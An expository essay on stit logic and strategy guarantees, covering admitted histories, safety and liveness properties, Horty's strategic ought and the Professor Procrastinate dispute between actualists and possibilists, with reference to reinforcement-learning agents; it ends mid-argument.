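# What a Safety Strategy Guarantees, and Whether the Guarantee Holds for Learned Agents

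## Histories, strategies and what it is to guarantee safety

A strategy guarantees an outcome if the outcome occurs in every course of events that can arise while an agent follows the strategy. Philosophers use this idea in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and in stit logic, a family of logics of action that developed in the 1980s around the phrase "sees to it that". Computer scientists use a similar idea when they prove that no run of a program can reach a forbidden state. Some researchers now apply both bodies of work to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The rule it learns, called a policy, is a strategy.

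These guarantees appeal to people who work on AI safety because they cover every case in a model, including those nobody thought to test. Their weak point is the phrase "can arise", because people disagree about whether to count courses of events in which the agent later lapses or somebody else interferes. Training may also produce behaviour that differs from the strategy proved safe. Discussing either problem first requires knowing what a course of events is, which parts of it the agent controls, and what a strategy leaves open.

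### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logicians picture the possible courses of events as a tree. Its nodes are moments, points at which something may be decided. The tree branches only towards the future, so every moment has one past but may have many futures. A history is one full course of events, represented by a complete path through the tree. H(m) is the set of histories that pass through moment m.

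Because several histories pass through m, a statement about the future may be true at m on one history and false on another. For example, "The apple will be peeled" is true at m only on the histories where somebody finishes peeling it. Logicians therefore evaluate statements at a moment and a history together.

Each of an agent's choices at m is a set of histories, and every history in H(m) belongs to exactly one choice. Making a choice keeps its histories possible and rules out all the others. *Logics of agency* (2018), lecture slides from the EASSS summer school on agent systems, adds that no choice at m can separate two histories that share a later moment, so an agent cannot choose today between two futures that diverge only tomorrow.

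Choices can be coarser than the branching of the tree. A gambler can choose to bet but cannot choose to bet and win, so the choice to bet contains both winning and losing histories. *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action* (Müller 2005) states the general rule that an agent's control over events can be no finer than the indeterminism in nature allows. If all of H(m) forms a single choice, the agent has nothing to decide at m.

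### The histories a strategy admits

A strategy covers many moments. *Strategic Oughts* (Horty 2001) treats it as a function from moments to actions available at those moments. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas 2024) lets the function return a set of actions, so a strategy can leave the agent some choice. This second version is more useful for safety, where a rule often forbids a few actions and allows any of the others.

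Write s(m) for the set of histories that lie in some choice the strategy s permits at m. The histories that s admits from m on are then:

Adm(s, m) = { h in H(m) : h is in s(m′) for every moment m′ on h with m′ = m or m′ later than m }

The strategy admits a history if it permits every choice the agent makes along that history, starting with the choice at m.

This definition differs from the printed formulas in applying its condition only to moments on the history h and in including m itself. Müller's printed condition applies to all moments later than m, wherever they are in the tree, and leaves m out. If m has two successors, that condition requires an admitted history to lie in the strategy's choice at both, but no history passes through both, so no history is admitted. Leaving m out also matters because, to prove his logic complete, Müller builds a small tree in which the agent's only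 real decision is at the root, where the strategy picks one of two branches. If the root did not count, the strategy would admit both branches and the construction would fail. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas include m in their formula, but they also apply the condition to later moments that are not on the history. The results they report for their own example fit the corrected definition.

The central definition is that a strategy s guarantees a statement A from m if A is true on every history in the admitted set Adm(s, m). If this set were empty, s would guarantee every statement, including contradictions. Müller cites an earlier result that the set is not empty as long as the strategy permits something at every moment and the agent is not a "busy chooser", someone who faces infinitely many real choices in a finite time. Agents that act in discrete steps are never busy choosers.

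Game theorists also speak of an "admissible strategy", but they mean one that no other strategy dominates, which is a different idea.

### A tree with five histories

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate their definitions with a tree small enough to check by hand. The tree first appeared in their 2022 paper, *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, where "guarantees" applied only to single actions.

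The agent starts at m and has two choices. K1 leads with certainty to a second moment, m′, and contains the histories h1, h2 and h3. K2 contains h4 and h5, each with probability 0.5. At m′ the agent chooses again: K3 contains only h1, while K4 contains h2, with probability 0.7, and h3, with probability 0.3. Each history has a numerical value and makes certain letters true:

| History | True statements | Value |
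|---|---|---|
| h1 | A | 7 |
| h2 | B, H | 8 |
| h3 | B, T | 4 |
| h4 | B, H | 10 |
| h5 | B, T | 5 |

One can read B as placing a bet, H and T as heads and tails, and A as abstaining. K2 is then a bet on a fair coin. K1 takes the agent to another table, where it may abstain or bet on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas discuss three strategies on this tree, which they call π1, π2 and π3. The other rows below apply the same definition to some of the remaining strategies.

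| Strategy | Permitted at m | Permitted at m′ | Histories admitted from m | Letters guaranteed | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | K1 | K3 | h1 | A | 7 |
| π2 | K2 | K3 | h4, h5 | B | 5 |
| π3 | K1, K2 | K3, K4 | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5 | none | 4 |
| π4 | K1 | K4 | h2, h3 | B | 4 |
| π5 | K2 | K4 | h4, h5 | B | 5 |
| π6 | K1, K2 | K4 | h2, h3, h4, h5 | B | 4 |

The strategy π2 permits K2 at m, which leaves h4 and h5. Neither history passes through m′, so what π2 permits at m′ does not affect them. Under the formula as printed, h4 and h5 would also have to lie in K3, so π2 would admit no histories. For π3, which permits every choice at both moments, the corrected definition gives all five histories, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report. The printed formula would exclude h4 and h5, leaving three.

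No strategy on this tree guarantees H. The agent can choose which coin to bet on, but no choice separates h2 from h3 or h4 from h5. Similarly, the policy that does best on average may guarantee less than one that does worse. K2 has the highest expected value, 7.5, but guarantees only 5, whereas π1 guarantees 7.

The phrase "from m" also matters. π2 and π5 admit the same histories from m, so they guarantee the same things from m. But from m′, π2 admits h1 and guarantees A, while π5 admits h2 and h3 and guarantees B. We would miss this difference if we examined only what can happen from the start.

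### What a guarantee leaves open

A statement is unavoidable at m if it is true on every history in H(m), whatever the agent does. Stit logicians call this historical necessity. On the five-history tree, "A or B" is unavoidable, but B alone is not, because B is false on h1, which stays open until the agent makes a choice that excludes it. Every strategy guarantees whatever is unavoidable, because a strategy admits only histories in H(m). But a strategy can also guarantee a statement that is avoidable, as π2 does with B. At m the agent has one strategy that guarantees A and another that guarantees B. No history makes both true, so A and B cannot both be unavoidable.

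A guarantee also does not imply that the agent follows the strategy. Müller makes this point while developing an operator for ongoing action, "is seeing to it that". Someone peeling an apple has a strategy that ends with a peeled apple, but may still put the knife down halfway. The strategy sets defaults for later choices, but the agent can still choose otherwise, and the histories on which the agent gives up remain in the tree. The guarantee is therefore conditional, and it does not cover how likely the agent is to keep to the strategy. If the agent does keep to it from m on, nothing that the tree allows will produce the bad outcome.

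A strategy's guarantee lasts as long as the agent follows the strategy. Suppose the agent has followed s from m to a later moment n. Any history that s admits from n coincides with the agent's actual path up to n. No choice can separate histories that have not yet divided, so that history also lies in every choice the agent made between m and n, and s therefore already admitted it from m. Anything true on every history admitted from m is thus true on every history admitted from n. The argument fails if the agent departs from s. For example, π2 guarantees B from m, but an agent that takes K1 by mistake and then resumes following π2 will choose K3 at m′ and end up on h1, where B is false.

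### Strategies that admit fewer histories

Much of the practical use of guarantees rests on a principle about sets. If a strategy s guarantees A from m, and s admits every history from m that another strategy t admits, then t also guarantees A from m, because A is true on all the histories from m that s admits.

Software verification relies on the same principle. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has a property if every sequence it can produce belongs to that set. The definition of a guarantee is the same, with strategies in place of programs and histories in place of sequences.

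The principle lets a designer prove that a permissive strategy, one that forbids only the dangerous choices, is safe, and leave the details to some other process. The proof also covers any narrower strategy that process produces. The two strategies need not agree at every moment, because only the histories they admit from the starting point matter.

A strategy that admits more histories than the proved one may still be safe, but it does not inherit the guarantee. Somebody has to check the additional histories, and a single bad one defeats the guarantee. For example, π2 guarantees B. π6 also allows the agent to take K1 at m, after which it must take K4. This adds two histories, and B is true on both, so π6 guarantees B too. If the agent may also take K3 at m′, the result is π3, which does not guarantee B because it admits h1, where B is false.

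### Safety and liveness

So far A could be any statement about a history. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of statement because they prove them by different methods. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider adopted this informal distinction and gave the first general definition of liveness.

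On their account, P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite initial part such that no infinite sequence beginning with that part is in P. Their examples include mutual exclusion (two processes never execute their critical sections at the same time) and partial correctness (a program never halts with a wrong answer). P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole sequence in P. Examples include termination and guaranteed service, which requires that the system eventually satisfies every request.

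If a system violates a safety property, an observer can tell at a definite step, but no finite period of observation can establish that a liveness property has been violated, because what it requires might still happen. A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The delivery arrives eventually" is a liveness property, but "the delivery arrives within fifty steps" is a safety property, because an observer knows by the fiftieth step whether it has been violated.

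Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a delivery drone might be required to reach a hospital without flying over a playground on the way. The safety part is that the drone never flies over the playground before it arrives, and the liveness part is that it arrives. In general, the safety part contains every sequence that, at each finite stage, could still be continued in a way that satisfies the requirement. The liveness part contains the sequences that satisfy the requirement, together with those that violate the safety part.

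A safety guarantee alone may be of little use to the people who want the work done. For example, a program that loops forever is partially correct because it never halts with a wrong answer.

### From a Markov decision process to a tree

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP) rather than a tree. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and rewards. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's hospital drone example, the states are the cells of a grid, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action succeeds with probability 0.7; otherwise the wind pushes the drone in one of the directions it did not choose. If a move would take the drone into a wall, the drone stays where it is.

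Unrolling an MDP turns it into a tree. The first visit to the starting state becomes the root. Each action available there becomes a choice, and each possible result of an action becomes a new moment, labelled with its transition probability from the MDP. Each new moment branches in the same way. A history is one complete run of the process, and its value is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted.

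A moment differs from a state because it includes the past. If the drone returns to a cell, the state is the same but the moment is new, so even a small MDP can have an infinite tree. Two different actions that bring the drone to the same cell also lead to two different moments. In open space, each of the four actions has four possible results, so there may be 16 moments one step from the root and more than a million five steps from it.

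Each moment in the tree has only one past, so a strategy can make the agent's choice depend on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning usually produces policies that depend only on the current state. Such a policy is a strategy that permits the same actions at every moment belonging to the same state.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Once the branches have probabilities, "guarantee" can mean three things. A sure guarantee is the kind defined above, which requires A to be true on every admitted history. A probability-one guarantee allows exceptions that together have probability zero. A threshold guarantee requires only that A have at least some stated probability, such as 0.99.

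Because of the wind, a property can have probability one without being surely guaranteed. An example is the liveness property that one of the drone's actions eventually succeeds. Each action fails with probability 0.3, so the chance of ten failures in a row is about six in a million, and the chance of an endless run of failures is zero. The property therefore has probability one. But the tree still contains the history in which every action fails, so no strategy surely guarantees the property.

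If a safety property has probability one under every way of following a strategy, the strategy guarantees it surely. If the strategy did not guarantee it surely, some admitted history would violate the property, and by Alpern and Schneider's definition the violation would be complete after finitely many steps. Given the actions taken, the probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the violation would have positive probability. The argument assumes that the tree leaves out transitions of probability zero. It fails for quantities that vary continuously, such as exact wind speed, because each single outcome has probability zero.

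When noise rules out a sure guarantee of safety, the usual fallback is to require that safety have at least some threshold probability. The wind can push the drone any way from any cell, so under every policy the drone could end up at the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore state the requirement with a probability. In their example, the drone should avoid the playground in at least 75% of possible executions. They express this in PCTL, a logic in which "A has probability at least 0.75" is a statement that can be true or false. An agent can surely guarantee such a statement even when it cannot surely guarantee A. On the five-history tree, π2 does not guarantee H, but it does guarantee that H has a probability of at least 0.5, and π4 guarantees at least 0.7.

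If a strategy permits several choices, the probability of A depends on which of them the agent makes. In their 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take the worst case, requiring a lower bound to hold for every possible policy when the policy is unknown. Applied to a permissive strategy, this means the bound must hold for every policy the strategy permits. π6 then guarantees H with probability only 0.5, since the agent may pick the fair coin. Threshold guarantees also carry over to strategies that admit fewer histories, because narrowing the permitted choices can only remove policies that the bound must cover.

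A threshold applies to a stated stretch of activity, so readers need to check what that stretch is. If a drone avoids the playground with probability 0.99 on each delivery, and the deliveries are independent, it has about a 37% chance of avoiding the playground on all of a hundred deliveries.

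## The view that a guarantee belongs to the strategy

A strategy's guarantee holds whether or not anyone follows the strategy, and some logicians think it should. They judge a strategy only by the histories it admits and ignore all others, including those in which the agent departs from the strategy.

The main argument for this view is that if we also counted the histories on which the agent departs from its strategy, no strategy would be safer than another. An agent that may depart at any moment can make any choice at any moment, so every history in H(m) would count, and each strategy would guarantee exactly what is unavoidable at m. Anyone who wants to count only some departures has to explain which ones and why.

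A second argument concerns blame. Suppose a railway's signals keep trains apart as long as drivers obey the rule against passing a red one. A driver breaks the rule and two trains collide. The rule did guarantee that trains would not collide. If we denied this, we would send engineers to look for a fault in the signalling plan when the fault lay with the driver. The railway might still install automatic brakes, but that would be a new system, not a correction to the old proof. In general, if a strategy guarantees safety on a tree and an accident happens anyway, either the agent departed from the strategy or the tree left something out.

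The third argument comes from the way people talk about unfinished actions, and it begins with a defect in the older stit logics.

### Agency in a single step

Stit logicians started with single choices. Their simplest operator is the Chellas stit, or cstit, named after Brian Chellas. At moment m on history h, an agent sees to it that A if A is true on every history in the choice that contains h. On the five-history tree, an agent that takes K2 sees to it that B, because B is true on both h4 and h5. The agent does not see to it that H, even on h4, where the coin lands heads, because K2 also contains h5, where H is false.

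By this definition everybody always sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The deliberative stit, or dstit, avoids this by also requiring that A be false on at least one history in H(m). Jan Broersen and Andreas Herzig note an odd side effect of this requirement in their survey *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies*, a chapter of *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (van Benthem, Ghosh and Verbrugge 2015). An agent can see to it that A and B are both true without seeing to it that A, when A was unavoidable and only B was up to the agent.

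Both operators have a property called success: if an agent sees to it that A, then A is true. This holds because h belongs to the choice the agent makes on h. Success is harmless for finished actions, such as "Jones buttered the toast", but wrong for actions still under way. "Carlos is building a house" can be true even if Carlos never finishes and no house ever exists. Linguists call this the imperfective paradox, and Müller uses it to test logics of ongoing action. Any operator with the success property fails the test, because such a logic must allow a case in which an agent was bringing A about although A is not true, never was and never will be.

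The one-step operators also give the wrong result when the agent does finish. An agent that follows π1 chooses K1 at m and K3 at m′, and ends up on h1, where A is true. Yet at m it does not see to it that A in either sense, because K1 also contains h2 and h3. Under these operators, it sees to it that A only at m′, when a single step remains.

A single choice constrains only the next step, so it leaves too many histories open. A single history is too narrow, because chance and other agents usually prevent anyone from guaranteeing one exact course of events. The set of histories that a strategy admits lies between these extremes.

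### Seeing to something that never happens

Müller therefore evaluates statements at a moment, a history and a strategy. His strategic necessity operator, [hs], expresses guarantees inside the logic: [hs]A is true at m under s if s guarantees A from m. His operator for ongoing action, istit ("is seeing to it that"), adds the second condition of the deliberative stit:

At m under s, the agent sees to it that A if s guarantees A from m and A is false on at least one history in H(m).

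Suppose an agent with strategy π1 takes K1 at m, as π1 requires, but gives in to temptation at m′ and bets. The coin lands tails, so h3 happens and A never comes about. At m, the agent was still seeing to it that A, because π1 admits only h1, where A is true, and A was avoidable. This is not a contradiction, because neither condition depends on which history actually happens. An istit statement has the same truth value on every history through the moment, so nothing the agent does at m′ can make it false that, at m, it was seeing to it that A.

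This view requires a fact about which strategy the agent has at m. Müller treats the current strategy, like the current moment, as something the context supplies. He ties it to the agent's plans and intentions, which people already discuss as objective matters, for instance in court. An agent that drops its plan at m′ has a different strategy from then on.

Müller uses the same apparatus to explain ability. An agent could be seeing to it that A if A is avoidable and the agent could guarantee A by changing its strategy from moment m onward. If the agent could be seeing to it that A but is not, it is refraining from doing so.

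The linguist David Dowty had earlier proposed that "is building a house" also be evaluated on a limited set of futures, which he called inertia futures, where events take their course without interference. Müller objects that Dowty did not explain what interference is. A strategy singles out an equally limited set of histories by a rule that one can write down.

But Müller's account treats lapses and outside interference differently. One of his examples is "John was crossing the street when a bus hit him". If the tree contains a history on which the bus hits John even though he keeps to his strategy, the strategy does not guarantee that he gets across, so by the definition he was never seeing to it that he crossed. McNamara, in a review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, makes a similar complaint about the one-step operators. Somebody fires a gun and hits the victim, but a gust of wind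 could have blown the bullet off course. No choice guaranteed the hit, so the shooter did not see to it that the bullet hit the victim, which McNamara says "smacks of getting away with murder".

Müller concedes that perhaps nobody in the real world has a strategy that guarantees anything non-trivial, since one can almost always invent a story in which it fails. He answers that the tree should represent a description of the situation, not the world itself, so it can omit earthquakes and breaking knives. For the guarantee to hold, the tree must omit outside interference that would spoil the result, but it can include the agent's own lapses.

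### The axioms

At any moment m, Müller's logic uses just two sets, H(m) and its subset Adm(s, m). A statement is historically necessary if it is true throughout H(m) and strategically necessary if it is true throughout Adm(s, m). Müller gives eight axioms and proves that, with the usual rules of modal logic, they yield everything that holds for all such pairs of sets.

Historical necessity obeys the modal logic S5. In words:

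- Whatever is unavoidable is true.
- If something is unavoidable, then it is unavoidable that it is unavoidable.
- If something is possible, then it is unavoidable that it is possible.

Strategic necessity follows a weaker logic, KD45. The second and third principles have counterparts for what a strategy guarantees and leaves possible, but the first does not, because the history that actually happens may not be one the strategy admits. A strategy can therefore guarantee something false. Axiom D replaces the first principle: if a strategy guarantees A, then A is true on at least one history it admits, so no strategy guarantees both A and not-A.

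The remaining two axioms link the two kinds of necessity. The first is that whatever can happen under the strategy can happen or, equivalently, that every strategy guarantees whatever is unavoidable. The second is that if A can happen under the strategy, then it is unavoidable that A can happen under the strategy. This means that what a strategy leaves open does not vary with the history that actually unfolds, which is very nearly the view that the guarantee belongs to the strategy. Combined with S5 and the first link, the second link implies the second and third principles for strategic necessity, so only D has to come from elsewhere.

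### Busy choosers

D holds only if every strategy admits at least one history from every moment. This condition can fail for busy choosers, who face infinitely many choices in a finite time.

Suppose an agent can press a button, or leave it alone, at one minute past noon, at half a minute past, at a quarter of a minute past, and so on. There are infinitely many choices after noon and no first one. The agent's strategy is to press the button if it has not pressed it before, and otherwise to leave it alone. This strategy permits exactly one action at every choice, but no agent can follow it. If the agent follows it and presses at some point, it had not pressed at any earlier point. But then the strategy required it to press at the point just before, and it did not. If the agent never presses, it breaks the strategy at one minute past noon. Every history therefore violates the strategy somewhere,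 so from noon on the admitted set is empty and the strategy's guarantees are worthless.

The trouble arises because no choice comes first. If the choices came faster and faster towards one minute past noon, the agent could begin with the first and comply one choice at a time. Müller excludes both kinds of busy chooser, which is simpler.

### Having a strategy and carrying it out

Broersen and Herzig present a later logic, G.STRAT, that covers several agents. It evaluates statements at a moment, a history and a list of strategies, one for each agent. The list is necessary because, as Horty had pointed out, many strategies can result in the same history. For example, π1 and π3 both admit h1. An agent that reaches h1 has made the same choices under either strategy, but π1 guarantees A and π3 does not.

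In G.STRAT, all the listed strategies must admit the history. This restores the success property: if an agent strategically sees to it that A, then A is true. A strategy guarantees the same things in both logics, but Müller's operator describes an agent that has a strategy and may still abandon it, while the G.STRAT operator describes an agent that is carrying one out.

A logic that can describe an agent carrying out a strategy is useful for safety properties, because preserving one may take a series of right choices. G.STRAT can state that an agent is following a strategy that keeps A true from now on and, separately, that it has such a strategy available. Alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to reason about what groups can achieve, expresses only the second and translates into G.STRAT. But G.STRAT is hard to reason with. With three or more agents, no algorithm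 can decide in general whether one of its formulas is satisfiable, and Broersen and Herzig identify a fragment with no finite axiom system of the standard kind.

### An agent who cannot tell two moments apart

So far, a strategy could make the agent's choice depend on anything in the past, including things the agent did not know. Broersen and Herzig illustrate the problem with a blind agent in a room with a switch that toggles the light. The agent wants the light on at the next step.

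| Strategy | Result if the light is off now | Result if the light is on now | Can the blind agent follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle only if the light is off | on | on | no |
| Toggle in either case | on | off | yes |
| Do nothing in either case | off | on | yes |

The first strategy guarantees the result from both moments, but it requires the agent to act differently at moments it cannot tell apart. *Representing Strategies* (Duijf and Broersen, 2016) defines a uniform strategy as one that assigns the same action to any two sequences of past states that the agent cannot distinguish. Two sequences are indistinguishable if they have the same length and the agent cannot tell them apart at any stage. The same actions must also be available in states the agent cannot distinguish, since otherwise it could tell them apart by its options.

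An agent can rely on a guarantee of A only if a single uniform strategy guarantees A from every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Uniformity alone is not enough. Suppose the light is off. "Toggle in either case" is uniform, and from this moment it guarantees that the light will be on. The blind agent cannot know this, because the same strategy would turn the light off if it were on. It has no uniform strategy that guarantees the light will be on in both cases. Limited knowledge reduces the number of strategies an agent can use, but it does not change what each strategy guarantees from a given moment.

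Duijf and Broersen also study strategies in the form people usually write them, as lists of rules that each have a condition and an effect. Such rules can express a uniform strategy only if their conditions can refer to what the agent knows, as in "if you know that the light is off, toggle". A list can go wrong in two ways. At some moment no rule may apply or several actions may comply, which leaves more open than the list's author may have intended. Or the rules may conflict, so that no action complies. If every history reaches such a conflict, no history satisfies the rules throughout, and any guarantee they seem to give is as empty as the busy chooser's.

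### From guarantees to obligations

Horty uses the histories a strategy admits to work out what an agent ought to do. The background is a puzzle about a single choice, in which you can keep $5 or bet it on a coin toss that leaves you with $10 or nothing. On an older theory, you ought to do whatever you do in the best possible history. In that history you bet and win, so you ought to bet. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it doubly strange that this follows whatever the odds are. In *Agency and obligation* (1996), Horty solves the puzzle by ranking the agent's choices by dominance, an idea from decision theory. Betting does not dominate keeping the money, because you might lose, so you have no obligation to bet.

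*Strategic Oughts* extends this from choices to strategies. Horty first limits a strategy's range to a set of moments called a field. The field starts at m and includes every moment between m and any later moment it contains. A strategy must specify a choice at each moment in the field that the agent can reach by following the strategy, and only at those moments. On this account, π2 and π5 are the same strategy, "take K2". This makes strategies easier to compare, but leaves no instruction for an agent that takes K1 by mistake.

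An agent is strategically able to see to it that A if some strategy in the field guarantees A. To rank the strategies, Horty gives each history a value. One strategy dominates another if every history it admits is at least as good as every history the other admits, and the reverse does not hold. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy in the field dominates it. The agent strategically ought to see to it that A if every optimal strategy guarantees A.

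If every strategy is dominated by a better one, none is optimal, and "every optimal strategy guarantees A" is trivially true for any A. Horty's general definition covers this case by requiring that, for each strategy that does not guarantee A, some strategy that does guarantee A dominates it. Every strategy at least as good as the dominating one must also guarantee A.

Ranking strategies in this way gives another reason to judge each by the histories it admits. To compare incompatible strategies, we need a set of histories for each. The agent will follow at most one of them, so its actual behavior cannot provide the sets for the others.

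On the five-history tree with its original values, no strategy dominates another. Taking K1 and then K3 yields 7, taking K1 and then K4 yields 8 or 4, and taking K2 yields 10 or 5. In every pair, the best result of each strategy beats the worst result of the other. All three are therefore optimal, and all they guarantee in common is what was unavoidable anyway. Now raise the value of h1 from 7 to 12:

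| Moments in the field | Strategy | Histories admitted from m | Values | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | K1 | h1, h2, h3 | 12, 8, 4 | yes |
| m | K2 | h4, h5 | 10, 5 | yes |
| m and m′ | K1, then K3 | h1 | 12 | yes |
| m and m′ | K1, then K4 | h2, h3 | 8, 4 | no |
| m and m′ | K2 | h4, h5 | 10, 5 | no |

If the field contains only m, neither choice dominates the other, and the agent has no obligation beyond what is unavoidable. If the field also contains m′, K1 followed by K3 dominates both alternatives. The agent then ought to see to it that A, and so ought to take K1.

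Dominance is a cautious standard and can leave two options unranked. For single choices, Horty can sometimes rank them by holding the other agents' choices fixed. Suppose one action yields 10 or 4 depending on what another agent does, and a second yields 9 or 3 in the same two cases. Comparing the histories directly doesn't rank the actions, because the first action's worst outcome (4) is below the second's best (9). But the first action is better whatever the other agent does, so it dominates. Holding other agents' choices fixed is harder with strategies, because another agent's later choices may depend on what the first agent has already done, and the strategic theory covers only one agent by itself.

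McNamara argues that dominance produces far too few obligations even for single choices. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can get there only by car. At any junction another driver could run a red light and kill you, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and on this view you have no obligation to keep your promise. People plainly rely on something more than dominance in such cases, even when they have no numerical probabilities.

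Limited knowledge also affects an agent's obligations. In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca rank only the actions an agent can knowingly perform, and arrive at an objective and a subjective version of what it ought to do.

In the example with h1 worth 12, whether the agent ought to take K1 depends on whether the field includes m′. With m′ included, K1 is obligatory because K3 is available afterwards. But an agent that takes K1 and then fails to take K3 gets 8 or 4, and might have done better with K2. Horty applies his strategic ought to a dispute about this kind of case. Possibilists hold that what an agent ought to do now depends on what it could do later, while actualists hold that it depends on what the agent would do later. An example is Professor Procrastinate, who would accept a task and never finish it.

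## The view that the agent's future lapses must be counted

Somebody invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. The book would then get no review, which is the worst outcome. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) describes the case this way. Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, devised the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published the best-known one in 1986.

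Actualists count the departures from a strategy that an agent would in fact make, not all the ones it could make. Procrastinate is able to write the review but would not, and actualists think this matters to whether he should accept.

We can draw the case as a tree with two moments. At m, he either accepts or declines. If he accepts, he reaches m′, where he either writes the review or puts it off.

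| History | Choice at m | Choice at m′ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | accept | write | 10 |
| h2 | accept | put it off | −5 |
| h3 | decline | none | 2 |

The values come from Nair's *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (2021), where a man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding and would behave badly if he went. That case has the same structure as this one.

The strategy "accept, then write" admits only h1, so it guarantees a review. Nobody in the debate denies this, but participants disagree about what Procrastinate should do at m, given that accepting would in fact lead to h2.

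### What he ought to do now

Possibilists hold that an agent ought to perform an act if and only if it is part of the best series of acts the agent can perform over the rest of their life, which is the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Procrastinate can bring about the best history, h1, by accepting and then writing, so on this view he ought to accept.

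Actualists such as Jackson and Pargetter judge each option by what would happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later. Accepting would lead to h2, worth −5, and declining would lead to h3, worth 2. Procrastinate therefore ought to decline.

This calculation uses the fact that Procrastinate would not write if he accepted, which the tree does not contain. Philosophers usually assume such facts for simplicity, but actualists can use probabilities instead. If Procrastinate would write with probability p, accepting has an expected value of 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. This exceeds 2, the value of declining, only if p is above 7/15, or about 47%. The threshold depends on the stakes. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman give the corresponding outcomes of a wedding case the values 20, −20 and 15, so the guest would need to be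 more than 87.5% likely to behave.

According to Douglas Portmore's securitism, an agent ought to follow the best course of action that they can now secure, and so ought to do whatever that course includes. Roughly, an agent can secure a course of action if they could now have permissible intentions and other attitudes that would lead them to carry it out. Suppose that at 2 pm Doug could ensure that he eats a healthy dinner at 6 pm only by coming to believe, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Because that belief would be impermissible, Portmore concludes that Doug has no obligation at 2 pm to eat the healthy dinner.

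Securitists therefore need to know whether a firm decision today would lead Procrastinate to finish the review. If it would, he ought to make that decision and accept. If he would put the work off no matter what he decided today, he ought to decline.

| View | What it counts after "accept" | What he ought to do at m |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | h1, because he can write | accept |
| Actualism | h2, because he would not write | decline |
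| Securitism, if a decision today would last | h1 | accept |
| Securitism, if no decision today would last | h2 | decline |

### Two obligations he cannot both fulfil

The actualist verdict in the table concerns only the choice at m. Jackson and Pargetter also apply their test to whole courses of action. If Procrastinate were to accept and write, the result would be worth 10, more than any alternative, so he ought to accept and write. But he also ought to decline, and he cannot do both.

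*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would not apply, and he would have no obligation to decline. So he can accept and write without leaving any of his obligations unfulfilled.

The two obligations are also answers to different questions. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate how to evaluate options from which set of options to consider. If we ask about accepting, the alternative is declining, but if we ask about accepting and writing together, the alternatives are other complete courses of action.

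Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but deny that he ought to accept. They must therefore reject an attractive principle of deontic logic, that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. This principle is a special case of inheritance, the rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Inheritance*, find evidence for and against the rule and argue that existing theories of "ought" do not reconcile this evidence.

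Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel had avoided the conflict in 1976. In Goldman's version, we first find the best immediate choice, judged by what would follow it, and then the best choice after that. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline and has no obligation to accept and write.

### Where Horty stands

Horty's account for single choices supports neither side. Accepting can yield 10 or −5 and declining yields 2, so neither dominates the other, and Procrastinate may do either. Nair points out the odd consequence that Procrastinate does not even have an obligation to avoid accepting and then failing to write, because accepting is permissible and does not rule out failing to write.

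Under the strategic ought, Procrastinate ought to accept if the field includes both m and m′. "Accept, then write" yields 10, "accept, then put it off" yields −5 and "decline" yields 2, so the first strategy dominates the other two. Horty's theory therefore agrees with possibilism, and he sees no obvious way to fit actualism into it.

McNamara explains that in Horty's framework, a statement about an open future is neither true nor false at a moment. Both h1 and h2 remain possible in the tree after Procrastinate accepts, so it is not settled at m that he would not write, and an actualist would have to add that information.

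Horty suggests that actualists may have in mind the conditional obligation that Procrastinate ought to decline given that he will not write. This holds in the tree because, without h1, the remaining values are −5 for accepting and 2 for declining. But Nair objects that possibilists also accept this conditional obligation, so the two sides cannot be disagreeing about it.

Nair proposes connecting Horty's theory with securitism by letting the field cover only the choices that the agent's present intentions control. If a decision today would last, the field includes m′ and Procrastinate ought to accept. If it would not, the field shrinks to m and he may either accept or decline, whereas securitists say he must decline. The two views differ here because Horty still counts both h1 and h2 as possible results of accepting, while securitists count only h2.

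### A first step towards disaster

Possibilists say Procrastinate should accept, even though accepting would produce the worst outcome. Making that outcome worse does not change their verdict. If somebody would die were he to accept and fail to write, so that the value of h2 fell from −5 to minus one million, the best history would still be h1, which begins with accepting.

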